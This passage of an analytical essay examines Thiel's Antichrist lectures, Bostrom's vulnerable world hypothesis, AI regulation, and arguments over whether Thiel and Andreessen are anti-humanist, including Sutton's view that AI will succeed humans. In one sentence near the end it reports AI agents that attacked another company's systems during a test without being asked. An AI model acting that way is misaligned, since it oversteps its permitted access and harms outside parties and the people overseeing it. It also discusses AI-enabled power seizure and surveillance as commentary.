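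In Girard's view, the Bible undermined scapegoating by telling such stories from the victim's side, as with Cain and Abel. Once people know that scapegoats are innocent, killing one no longer brings peace. People have therefore lost their oldest way of stopping violence, and they have since acquired nuclear weapons, which countries want partly because other countries have them. Thiel takes from this his sense that the danger is real and his distrust of crowds, and he calls a world state the biggest crowd possible.

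Girard instead concluded that people needed only to behave as Christ recommended, though Church Life Journal's *The Revelation Failed* notes that in his last book he decided they had not listened. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that Mother Teresa was a greater saint than the emperor Constantine, but that part of him still prefers Constantine's Christianity, which was backed by an army.

*The Straussian Moment* also shows how much Thiel's view has changed. He wrote there that technology now let "a tiny number of people" do unprecedented damage, and that this demanded "more security at the expense of less freedom". He dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union as an anachronism. While explaining the ideas of the philosopher Leo Strauss, he suggested that Echelon, a network intelligence services use to intercept communications, was a better path to world peace than the United Nations. He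 went on to find Strauss's approach inadequate, so he may not have fully endorsed Echelon. But he was speaking for himself when he called for more security in the opening, and that is the same step from fear to control that he now attributes to the Antichrist's followers.

### From an essay to a lecture tour

By 2024 Thiel had a theory of how the Antichrist might take power. Two of his favourite novels, by Vladimir Solovyov (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson (1907), describe a charming man who comes to rule the world, but neither explains convincingly why people submit to his hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied a plausible reason. The short American film *One World or None* (1946) presented international control as the only alternative to destruction, and in Thiel's theory a modern Antichrist could take power by constantly repeating that warning.

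Thiel prefers to call the choice "Antichrist or Armageddon" rather than "one world or none". Anyone who wants to live has to pick one world over none, but his version makes both options sound terrible, which he hopes will push people to look for a third. It's a good point about framing, though he says little about the third option beyond recommending economic growth, and trade treaties negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade.

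Thiel's first essay with Sam Wolfe, *Voyages to the End of the World*, looks for the same pattern in fiction. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, Farrow calls it a "wild tour" of Francis Bacon, Jonathan Swift, the comics writer Alan Moore and the manga artist Eiichiro Oda. According to Harici, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Bacon at first joined science closely to Christianity, but that the bond had broken by the time he wrote *New Atlantis*, his story of an island devoted to research. Moore's *Watchmen* fits Thiel's theory best, because its villain kills millions of New Yorkers with a fake alien to frighten the Americans and the Soviets into making peace.

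In the San Francisco lectures, Thiel began to name people. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him saying that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He used the phrase "legionnaires of the Antichrist" for Nick Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. He said they argue for world government in order to stop science.

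The description fits none of them well. Thunberg spent years telling politicians to listen to scientists. Yudkowsky comes closest, since he wants an international ban on training very powerful AI and wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates the ban. But he wants to stop only one technology, and the states enforcing his ban would remain separate.

Thiel also described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and compared them to the mark of the beast in Revelation, without which nobody can buy or sell. Gazetteer SF quotes the scholar Brad Onishi, who found little in the lectures that Thiel had not already said at the Hoover Institution in 2019, at Oxford in 2023 and to Cowen.

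Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. Tuddenham reports that at every stop he argued that regulating technology, and AI in particular, helps the Antichrist. In his account of the Rome visit, which Il Foglio translated, Thiel says he is interested in the Antichrist because nobody else talks about him, and for most of Christian history people would have taken such silence as a sign that the Antichrist was coming.

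The Nashville lectures were the most partisan. Motycka reports in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* that the organizers banned journalists, pens and notebooks from the Masonic hall, and that his newspaper had recordings within an hour of the end. According to Tuddenham, Thiel said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo were both using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He said Obama knows that "the Democrats have no ideas, but they can at least oppose AI". He claimed that the pope had written his encyclical on AI to distract people from the church's child abuse scandals. Leo told his cardinals two days after his election in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, which suggests that he was already concerned about it, though it doesn't rule out the motive Thiel alleged.

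VisuNews attended the third Nashville lecture, in which Thiel blamed Yudkowsky and people like him for holding back AI and new financial instruments. He then offered the audience a handful of cash to show that everybody values money they can spend without permission. Uniting Now (2026), an anonymous newsletter, reports that he also compared a future Democratic president to the Antichrist and predicted that the Vatican would not resist such a president. This account is second-hand and should be treated with caution, though it would fit his complaint in San Francisco that Vice President Vance is "too close to the Pope", which he attributed to his fear of any union between church and state.

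### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel argues mainly against Bostrom's essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Physicists in the 1930s didn't know whether a bomb would need rare, expensive material. If it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, cities could not have survived, because a few people out of billions would have wanted to destroy one.

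Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will eventually produce something like this, which will very probably devastate civilization unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, police can't reliably prevent crimes planned in secret, governments can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would do almost anything.

Arithmetic shows why he thinks the policing would have to be "extremely effective". Suppose one person in the world seriously tries to set off such a weapon each year.

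| Share of attempts that police stop | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance of a disaster in a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

American police solve little more than half of all murders, and only after they happen. Bostrom imagines a state that does much better because everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calls the collar a "freedom tag" and says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how governments might abuse it.

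Thiel is right that this would be a terrifying amount of power and that Bostrom takes it seriously as an option. But Bostrom claims only that nobody can be confident the hypothesis is false. He counts protection as one reason for surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh, and warns that surveillance could lead to permanent totalitarianism. He also doesn't want to stop science, which he thinks would be unrealistic and very harmful.

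Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom hopes to change the culture "so that nobody will have heterodox ideas anymore". Bostrom's essay is about people who want to commit mass murder, and he doubts that changing minds could work well enough, since even a few such people would be too many.

Thiel never explains what he would do if someone did invent one of Bostrom's "black ball" technologies. If cheap, city-destroying weapons are impossible, he can reject Bostrom's remedy without giving anything up. But he accepts that bioweapons and AI may be that dangerous, so he needs another way to stop the few people who would use them for mass destruction. Vitalik Buterin proposes developing defensive technologies for this purpose, and Thiel's argument would be stronger if he adopted that proposal.

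### From regulation to world government

Few people who want to regulate AI are asking for everyone to be monitored with collars and cameras. Thiel's argument therefore depends on ordinary regulation growing into world tyranny, which is its weakest step.

Thiel does have some evidence. The economist Robert Higgs showed in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government gained powers in each major emergency of the twentieth century and never gave all of them back. Cowen suggested to Thiel that the world was more likely to break up into disorderly feudalism than to unite, and said he could hardly imagine China taking over India. Thiel replied that after September 11 he too would have expected chaos. Instead there was less terrorism than people feared and far more tracking of money and people. American law now makes banks around the world report on their American customers, so one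 strong government can create something close to global control without a world state.

But the fear of nuclear war is the best test of his theory, and the theory mostly fails. In 1946, the year of *One World or None*, the United States proposed giving an international authority control over all dangerous nuclear work. Three years later, more than a hundred members of Congress sponsored a resolution in favour of a world federation. People had perhaps never been so frightened or so open to world government. Yet the Soviet Union rejected the American plan, and no federation was formed. Fear instead led the two countries to arm against each other with tens of thousands of warheads, as Girard might have predicted.

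Later treaties were much narrower. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, a few hundred international inspectors check nuclear material in most of the world's countries. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty has not produced a world government, and North Korea was able to leave it. But its enforcement has also done harm, which helps Thiel's case. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

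The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. If arms control leads towards tyranny, it should get stronger over time, but governments keep abandoning it.

Climate policy, Thunberg's cause, is similar. Fortune (2026) points out that the Paris agreement sets targets that national legislatures and courts carry out, under governments that voters can remove. The United States has left the agreement twice. Covid frightened nearly everyone at once, and many governments responded with very strict controls. But most of the controls ended within three years, and the pandemic treaty that countries adopted in 2025 states that the World Health Organization cannot order lockdowns.

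AI laws so far are mostly national or regional. The European Union's AI Act exempts military uses, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for world control. It also bans governments from giving citizens social scores and restricts police use of facial recognition in public, so it limits surveillance as well as companies. China requires chatbots to uphold socialist values, and its government has no intention of sharing power with the EU. A United Nations advisory body that reported on AI in 2024 chose not to recommend an international agency for the time being. Even Obama, by Tuddenham's account, asked only that Democrats in the House of Representatives prepare a framework for discussing AI policy.

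Thiel's best reply is that regulation can be global without a world government. He told Ross Douthat that America's drug and nuclear regulators in effect decide for everyone, because other countries defer to them. He said nobody could design a small modular reactor and just build it in Argentina. That example is weak, because Argentina began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014, and the project stalled mainly for financial reasons. But other countries do defer to American regulators, and that could spread one country's mistakes around the world.

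AI may also become harder to control by treaty than uranium. Thiel says that stopping dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". For now it wouldn't, because the most powerful models need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and visit. But according to one 2024 estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $3,000 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. If such a model were truly dangerous, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough, and governments would face something like Bostrom's choice. This is the strongest case for Thiel's worry, but it is also a reason to use the years before then to develop defences that don't require watching everybody.

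### Who would use the surveillance

Douthat raised a different problem in the 2025 interview. He suggested that surveillance technology of the kind Palantir sells might be useful to a world dictator. Thiel answered that there were many possible scenarios and that he obviously didn't think this was what he was doing. Douthat agreed that Thiel had no such intention, but he hadn't asked about Thiel's intentions, and a tyrant can use a tool that somebody else built for a better purpose.

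Thiel argues that the Antichrist's character has changed. In earlier centuries, he says, the Antichrist might have looked like Dr. Strangelove, the mad scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film (Fortune, 2026). He thinks people now fear such scientists too much to follow one, so anyone who wants to rule the world must promise to stop them.

Even if Thiel is right about how a dictator would win power, the dictator would still have to keep it. East Germany, Thiel's own comparison for a world state, employed about one full-time secret police officer for every 180 people. A world government with the same ratio would need about 45 million officers, any of whom might disobey. AI that could watch and listen to everyone would remove the need for these officers. The fast progress in AI that Thiel defends would therefore make the tyranny he fears much easier to maintain, whatever its ideology.

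Thiel has noticed at least part of this. He reminded Cowen that he used to ask why nobody calls AI communist if people call cryptocurrency libertarian, and said that AI's tendency to concentrate power still made him uncomfortable. But in the lectures he treats the people who want to slow AI as the threat. He also praised the Cold War CIA for being "sort of this rogue thing", which suggests that he objects less to secret power when he thinks it is on the right side.

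Some critics apply Thiel's description of the Antichrist to Thiel himself. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* notes that he expects the Antichrist to talk about Armageddon nonstop, and that Thiel talks about it almost constantly. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, points to his fortune, his influence and his technology for watching citizens. These comparisons are entertaining but prove little, except that the description is loose enough to fit many people.

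### What theologians object to

In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, Thiel's favourite verse, Paul writes that sudden destruction will come upon people when they are saying "peace and safety". Thiel calls that phrase the slogan of the Antichrist. But Paul doesn't mention the Antichrist there, and Christians usually think the verse is about complacent people whom the end will surprise. Read that way, it describes people who ignore warnings of disaster better than people who give them. Thiel also cites Matthew 24:6, where Jesus tells his followers not to be alarmed by rumours of war. That verse supports his argument better, because Jesus has just warned them about false messiahs.

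Farrow, a theologian, thinks Thiel misunderstands the restrainer, and proposes to go "backward from Peter Thiel to the Apostle Paul". Paul mentions the restrainer to calm readers who feared the end had already come. He doesn't ask them to identify it, let alone take on its role.

Thiel's reading of Schmitt owes much to Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian and a leading scholar of Girard. Palaver had argued that Schmitt's restrainer holds back violence only with more violence, much as Girard's mob does when it kills a scapegoat, so a Christian can't simply take its side. Thiel partly agrees, and told Cowen that anti-communism was "pretty violent, pretty hard to morally justify, not really that Christian". But he still seems to think it was worth it, and Palaver used Schmitt's career to show the dangers of that kind of reasoning.

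Thiel's lectures are also hard to reconcile with Girard's theory of scapegoating. Thiel explained the theory to Cowen using the example of a village that ends its quarrels by accusing a random old woman of witchcraft. In San Francisco, he told a crowd that a young activist and two writers serve the Antichrist. He could say that he was criticizing their ideas, but Girard, his teacher, often warned about crowds that unite against a few named enemies.

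Seen & Unseen notes that Britain's rulers cast Napoleon as the Antichrist and their own country as the new Israel, and warns that such beliefs could lead to a reactionary politics as destructive as whatever they oppose. Christians have also identified Nero and various popes as the Antichrist, and the world did not end. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* is more sympathetic to Thiel. It agrees that a society without religion may turn to surveillance and "a false unanimity", but it proposes the sacraments as the cure and argues that no election or technology can replace them.

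Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, published an essay in the journal Le Grand Continent two days before Thiel began speaking in Rome, according to Yuin Labs' *Termites*. Benanti has long argued for what he calls "algorethics", building moral limits into machines so that people stay responsible for important decisions. He also sat on the United Nations body that decided against proposing an AI agency. His position directly challenges Thiel's theory because he wants limits on AI for the sake of human freedom and has so far sought them mainly through voluntary pledges and advice.

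### The effective altruists' reply and Lonsdale's defence

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon "because no one's worried about it". Effective altruists similarly look for neglected problems, but they also ask how large a problem is. The fact that few people worry about something doesn't show that it is dangerous.

They can also reply that they have worried about world tyranny for years. In a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed at a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thought world government would make tyranny last longer because people would have no freer country to compare with their own. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, counts a permanent dystopia as an existential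 catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues published a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a country. It recommends checks on AI companies and governments, nearly the opposite of what Thiel says such people want.

Thiel told his Nashville audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Its followers have influenced the field, and some of them favour international limits on AI. Even a movement that takes both extinction and tyranny seriously could underestimate how easily a body set up to prevent extinction might lead to tyranny. That would be a useful criticism, but Thiel would have to show which of the movement's proposals carry that risk, and he rarely discusses any of them in detail.

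Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost 25 years, gives the most sympathetic reply to the critics in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He admits that readers could be forgiven for ignoring an ordinary venture capitalist who took up this subject, but he thinks Thiel has earned a hearing and that old models can help people think about new problems.

The story of a ruler who gains power by promising safety is easy to remember, and it draws attention to a danger that people who fear a catastrophe may overlook. But a story used as a model is most useful when people can tell whether it is working. Cowen asked Thiel what he would watch to judge whether the West was muddling through or heading for disaster. Thiel replied that he didn't think it was "a really empirical question", and that if he agreed to name any variables, Cowen would already have won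 half the argument.

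## Whether their positions are anti-humanist

Critics who call Thiel and Andreessen anti-humanist use the word to make at least four different claims, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

| Claim | Somebody who has openly held it |
|---|---|
| Humans are not what history is about | Nick Land, who thinks mankind is only the temporary host of capitalism |
| Humans should become something different | Transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom |
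| AI or other posthuman beings may replace humans | The computer scientist Richard Sutton |
| Most people now alive count for little | Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote that a healthy aristocracy accepts the sacrifice of countless people for its sake |

A humanist can support changing people, since a woman who wants her father to live to 150 is not against him. The other claims are much harder to reconcile with humanism.

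### Who history is for

Land's view fits the two men least. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Thiel warned against the idea that technology "has a momentum or will of its own". He thought the fate of the world might depend on a single person who built the right machinery, which credits individuals with more power over events than most historians do. In *Against Edenism* (First Things, 2015), he wrote that God "works through us" to build the kingdom of heaven on Earth. On that view people don't make history alone, but God makes it for their benefit, and most Christians believe something similar.

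Andreessen writes in the manifesto that the techno-capital machine is "not anti-human" and "may be the most pro-human thing there is", because it serves people. He also describes technology's highest purpose as advancing life, here and among the stars. That line is vaguer, since a planet of intelligent machines might count as life, but the lines leading up to it are all about having more people. The weakness in his position is that he gives nobody the authority to stop the machine. His claim that it serves people is therefore a prediction about where markets lead, and he has no plan in case it is wrong.

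### The June 2025 interview

Much of the charge against Thiel rests on a few seconds of his interview with Ross Douthat, which Heer quotes. Douthat said that many people in AI hoped it would let them escape their mortal bodies by creating a successor species or by merging mind and machine. He then asked, all at once, whether this was fantasy, hype or delusion, and whether Thiel worried about it. Thiel said "Um, yeah", which could have answered any of these questions.

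Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", and Douthat told him he was hesitating. Thiel said he didn't know and twice began a sentence without finishing it. When Douthat said the hesitation was long, Thiel replied that there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel said "Yes", then added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems."

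Heer's one-sentence summary of what came next covers Thiel's hope that technology will defeat death and so fulfill Christianity's promise of eternal life, but leaves out his complaint about transhumanism. The Baptist theologian Albert Mohler (2025) quotes that complaint in *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?* Thiel said that, from the standpoint of orthodox Christianity, "these things don't go far enough", because transhumanists change only the body and "you also need to transform your soul". Mohler doesn't consider Thiel an orthodox Christian but thought this a key insight.

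These remarks suggest a fairly innocent explanation of the hesitation. "Endure" can mean that humans go on existing or that they stay as they are, and Thiel plainly doesn't want them to stay as they are. The apostle Paul might have hesitated too, since he told the Corinthians that "we shall all be changed". Torres, a fierce critic of the tech industry, draws a similar distinction in *Human Extinction* (2023) between our species disappearing and its doing so without leaving successors. Somebody who cares only about avoiding the second could say that "the human race" should survive and mean its machine descendants.

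Thiel never said which he meant. He had just heard the words "successor species" and could have rejected the idea, but he didn't. However, he said he wanted "us" to solve the problems, which suggests that he expects humans to be around afterwards. His pause is poor evidence against his spoken "yes", especially since he often speaks haltingly.

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thinks Thiel was unfair to transhumanists. In *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, Cannon (2025) replies that many of them hope for something close to the Christian vision, with immortal bodies and exalted minds. He says that even those who want to copy their minds into computers mostly expect those minds to have bodies of some kind. He believes Thiel is himself a Christian transhumanist.

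Like Thiel, Cannon fears a single world power and identifies it with the Antichrist. But he points out that AI could help to centralize power as well as to resist it, so he rejects "indiscriminate acceleration". Thiel warns that people may surrender their freedom to somebody who promises safety, and Cannon thinks they may also surrender it to somebody who promises progress. Cannon wants to transform humanity at least as much as Thiel does, but this hasn't made him an accelerationist.

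### Thiel on death

Thiel has wanted to abolish death for a long time. In 2009 he listed the things he stood against, and beside very high taxes and totalitarianism he put "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". The Federalist (2014) notes that the last session of his 2012 Stanford course was mainly about overcoming death through the Singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. *Zero to One*, the bestseller that came out of the course, covers the subject much less, so people who know Thiel only from the book may underestimate how much it matters to him.

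Thiel told Douthat that early modern thinkers such as Francis Bacon and the Marquis de Condorcet had expected science to deliver immortality, and that science had to compete with Christianity, which already promised a physical resurrection. He also recalled that in PayPal's early days the whole company went to a "freezing party", which was like a Tupperware party except that the hosts sold contracts to freeze the guests' bodies, or just their heads, after death.

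Thiel's fullest argument is in *Against Edenism*, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Chance rules nature, and sooner or later chance kills everybody.
2. So nobody can be immortal except in a place "where no accidents can happen".
3. The Bible promises such a place, a new Earth with no sea, the sea being its symbol of chaos.
4. Science also pushes chaos back, as when Goethe's Faust reclaims land from the sea.
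5. So Christians should treat science as an ally and help to build the kingdom now.

The second step is sound, because medicine alone could let people live very long lives but could not make them immortal. Even with the average lifespan of 1,400 years that Bostrom gives for people who stay young, accidents and other misfortunes would leave only about 1 person in 1,300 alive at age 10,000.

The last step is hard to reconcile with the rest of Thiel's thinking. He says the Antichrist will come to power by promising safety, and a world without accidents is the most complete safety anyone could promise. He could answer that God would govern this world, while a dictator would govern the Antichrist's. But he also says that people can partly achieve a world without accidents in the present, and they would need inspectors, rules and sensors to do it, which he distrusts.

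Some opponents of life extension think Thiel's hope is inhuman. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in First Things in 2001 that people take life seriously, and love and create as they do, because they know it will end. Death may well have this effect. But people who lived to 40 could have said the same about living to 80, and hardly anybody now thinks those extra years made life shallow. Kass's argument is more convincing against living forever than against living to 150, and for now medicine can offer 150 years at most.

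Thiel has a bleaker reason for holding on to the hope that science and technology are heading somewhere. The American Conservative quotes him telling a sceptical interviewer that if people stop believing this, they won't return to medieval Christianity but will "become fully epicurean", meaning that they will enjoy themselves and let the world drift. Still, he wants to transform people because he thinks death is a terrible thing to happen to them, which is a humanist's reason.

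### What Andreessen wants people to become

Andreessen is less ambitious than Thiel. He hopes AI will prevent many common causes of death, but in the manifesto he doesn't promise to abolish death itself. He wants people to transform themselves "deliberately and systematically", mainly by learning technical skills. He also endorses what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, and explains that this means "taking people as they are".

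Andreessen does expect people and machines to form "new cybernetic systems", but the example he gives is companies, which have existed for centuries. According to his firm's summaries of two podcasts from 2026, he takes a similar view of AI. In Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he describes it as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" more than a replacement for people. A month later, in Malice and Andreessen (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, he argues that it will expand what humans can do. Using AI in this way is no more transhumanist than wearing glasses.

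### Sutton and the successor view

Richard Sutton shows what it looks like when somebody really does accept that AI may replace humans. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In September 2025 he gave Patel four reasons why power will pass to AI or to humans whom technology has enhanced:

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world.
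2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The last step is the weakest. Physicists don't rule presidents, because armies, votes and property also bring power. But humans did gain power over chimpanzees, and the gap in intelligence between a superintelligent AI and humans might be more like the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

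Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, not that anyone should be pleased about it. Sutton has separate reasons for being pleased. He says that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building one would be a great success. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, in which dust became stars, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He says people can choose whether to regard these beings as their offspring or as strangers. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends welcoming them with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

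Patel accepted the four steps but didn't find them reassuring. He pointed out that nobody would happily hand the future to the Nazis just because they were human too. He also said that a Russian who was tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. Sutton replied that humanity's record is far from perfect and that people shouldn't feel entitled to run things because they were here first. But he agreed that change should be voluntary, which concedes a great deal, because billions of people would refuse if asked to let AI take over from humanity.

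Andreessen's attitude to machines is almost the opposite of Sutton's. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Andreessen writes, "All the machines work for us." If AI systems turn out to have feelings, his position may be badly wrong, but the error would be favouring humans too much.

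Thiel's clearest statement on whether computers will replace people is in *Zero to One*, where he and Masters write that "computers are complements for humans, not substitutes". Their best example is PayPal, which was losing huge sums to credit-card fraud around 2000. Software alone failed because the thieves changed their methods, so Max Levchin's team had the software flag suspicious payments and people make the final decision. Palantir's products grew out of this idea.

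This is a humanist view of computers, but it was based on what computers could do at the time. Thiel and Masters mocked a Google system that had been trained on 10 million images from YouTube videos and could identify a cat 75 percent of the time, a task a four-year-old can do flawlessly. They said that being replaced by computers was a worry for the 22nd century. Public AI models now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so Thiel needs a new reason to think that people and computers will keep complementing each other.

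So neither man holds the successor view, but both come close to accepting the premises from which Sutton derives succession. Both doubt that anybody will govern the whole world, and they want to make sure nobody does. Andreessen also wants to drive intelligence "to infinity". He writes that smart societies outperform less smart ones "on virtually every metric", and that humans are the planet's "apex predator". Both claims support Sutton's last step.

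To avoid Sutton's conclusion, Andreessen has to argue that AI doesn't want anything and so will never compete with people for power. He gave that answer in 2023. Since then, AI agents trying to pass a test have attacked another company's systems, though nobody asked them to attack anything. Andreessen sincerely wants humans to remain in charge, but he opposes most proposals for keeping them there.

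### Whether most people count

Heer's broadest charge is that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are "sick of the human species" and want to escape from people they consider inferior. His evidence is uneven. He mentions Mark Zuckerberg's cuts to his philanthropy and Jeff Bezos's wedding in Venice, which aren't evidence of what Thiel believes. He also lists floating cities among Thiel's escape routes, but Thiel said in 2017 that they were not quite feasible and still very far off.

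*The Education of a Libertarian* is better evidence for Heer's view. Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and that libertarians should look for an escape from politics, including from the mass of voters, whom he called the "unthinking demos". He complained that growing numbers of welfare recipients and giving women the vote had made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron. After an outcry, he added that he didn't think any class of people should lose the vote, but that he had little hope voting would make things better.

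Someone can have a low opinion of voters and still want good things for them, as many economists do. But people also use their votes to protect themselves from those who have other plans for them. Thiel hoped to open new spaces for freedom in cyberspace, outer space and on the oceans, but wrote almost nothing about the people who would stay behind.

In *Against Edenism* (2015), Thiel worries about the six billion people in poorer countries who face shortages and pollution every day, and about Manhattan rents that rise faster than wages. Some of his evidence is weak. He says that people in rural India eat fewer calories than they did in 1970. The economists Angus Deaton and Jean Drèze also found a decline there, but suggested that people may have needed less food because they were healthier and did less heavy labour. Still, if Thiel thought that most people counted for little, he would have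 had no reason to write about their hardships.

Andreessen's best defence is that he wants far more people, at least 50 billion, but wanting more people doesn't necessarily mean caring about them. He says that "scientists, technologists, artists, and visionaries" will come from these billions, which would make the others valuable mainly for the geniuses among them. But he also writes that he believes in humanity "individually and collectively", and he wants to make everyone rich, including people who will never invent anything.

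Andreessen's contempt for Nietzsche's Last Man is harder to reconcile with that. He insists that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but the Last Man is a kind of person, and the passage Andreessen quotes compares his species to the flea. Many people want the Last Man's comfort and security. Thiel's view of Nietzsche doesn't support Andreessen either. He calls Nietzsche the "first environmental philosopher" for wanting to return to nature, and thinks Faust was morally superior to Nietzsche.

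### "Zero" introspection

In March 2026 Andreessen told the podcaster David Senra that he had "zero" introspection, or "as little as possible". He said people who dwell on the past get stuck in it, and his advice, quoted in UnHerd, was "Move forward. Go." He also said that 400 years ago it would never have occurred to anybody to be introspective, and he blamed Freud's Vienna for a "guilt-based whammy" that taught people to criticize themselves when they should have been building companies and empires.

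Andreessen's history is wrong. Montaigne published the first of his *Essays*, which are largely about himself, in 1580. In *It Matters that Marc Andreessen is Sometimes Really Dumb*, Michaelson adds other examples of introspection, including Augustine, the Catholic practice of confession, and several great men of the type Andreessen admires, such as Benjamin Franklin. Michaelson also thinks Andreessen confuses introspection with rumination, the habit of going over the same regrets repeatedly. Psychologists have linked rumination to depression, so part of Andreessen's advice is reasonable. Ian Leslie (2026), in *Against Introspection*, likewise thinks Andreessen is partly right and partly wrong.

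In *Marc Andreessen's Dangerously Unexamined Life*, Futrelle (2026) connects zero introspection, which he calls "a permission slip for zero accountability", to anti-humanism. He says that people use the same parts of the brain to understand themselves and others, so someone who stops examining himself also becomes worse at imagining other people's lives. The overlap is real but doesn't prove this, because a person might use those regions constantly to think about other people and rarely about himself. Kindness and introspection also often occur separately.

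The remarks are a bigger problem for Andreessen's use of Nietzsche. In his manifesto, he quotes a passage that describes the Last Man as the most despicable of men because he "can no longer despise himself". Nietzsche thought that people had to find fault with themselves before they could become anything greater. By that account, someone who refuses on principle to second-guess himself lacks the same capacity for self-criticism that the Last Man lacks.

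### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, link both men's ideas to a larger group of ideologies. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that seven movements popular in Silicon Valley belong together: transhumanism, extropianism (an early, very optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They say its followers use visions of utopia or extinction to excuse the harm technology does now, such as biased algorithms and environmental damage. Jag Bhalla and Nathan Robinson called Andreessen's manifesto a "perfect example" of these ideologies.

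Some of the history is accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But an idea's origins don't establish what its supporters want today, and wanting to cure dementia doesn't involve deciding who may have children.

Gebru and Torres's grouping also puts bitter opponents together. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies, and Thiel told a crowd that Bostrom and Yudkowsky serve the Antichrist, yet all four would belong to it. Ozy Brennan, writing in the effective-altruist magazine *Asterisk*, objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, themselves left-wing transhumanists, call the thesis a conspiracy theory.

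Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that opponents sometimes share assumptions. Bostrom and Andreessen disagree about how fast technology should advance, but both imagine enormous numbers of people living in space. Such numbers can make people alive today seem trivial. Bostrom, for example, calculated that a slightly lower risk of extinction would justify delaying the settlement of space by millions of years. But Andreessen's argument for AI concerns people alive today. He accuses those who would slow it of murder because patients and drivers will soon die without it.

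### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, whose title means "magnificent humanity", offers a rival account of why people matter. Leo describes humanity's splendour as a gift from God that Christ fully revealed and no machine can replace. He writes that AI brings "new forms of dehumanisation" and that people have "an urgent duty to remain profoundly human". He says true progress comes from "a heart open to others" and a mind willing to listen.

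On this account, nobody has to earn their worth. Andreessen, by contrast, writes that man "was meant to be useful, to be productive, to be proud", and he believes in self-respect "when earned". This difference matters most if machines become better than people at nearly everything. Anna, whose gardening is worth 80 cents a day once machines are cheap, would lose much of what Andreessen says she was made for, but in Leo's view she would lose only income. Andreessen could reply that work is good for people, as popes have also taught, and that he wants a welfare system for those who can't manage, but he offers little explanation of why Anna would still matter.

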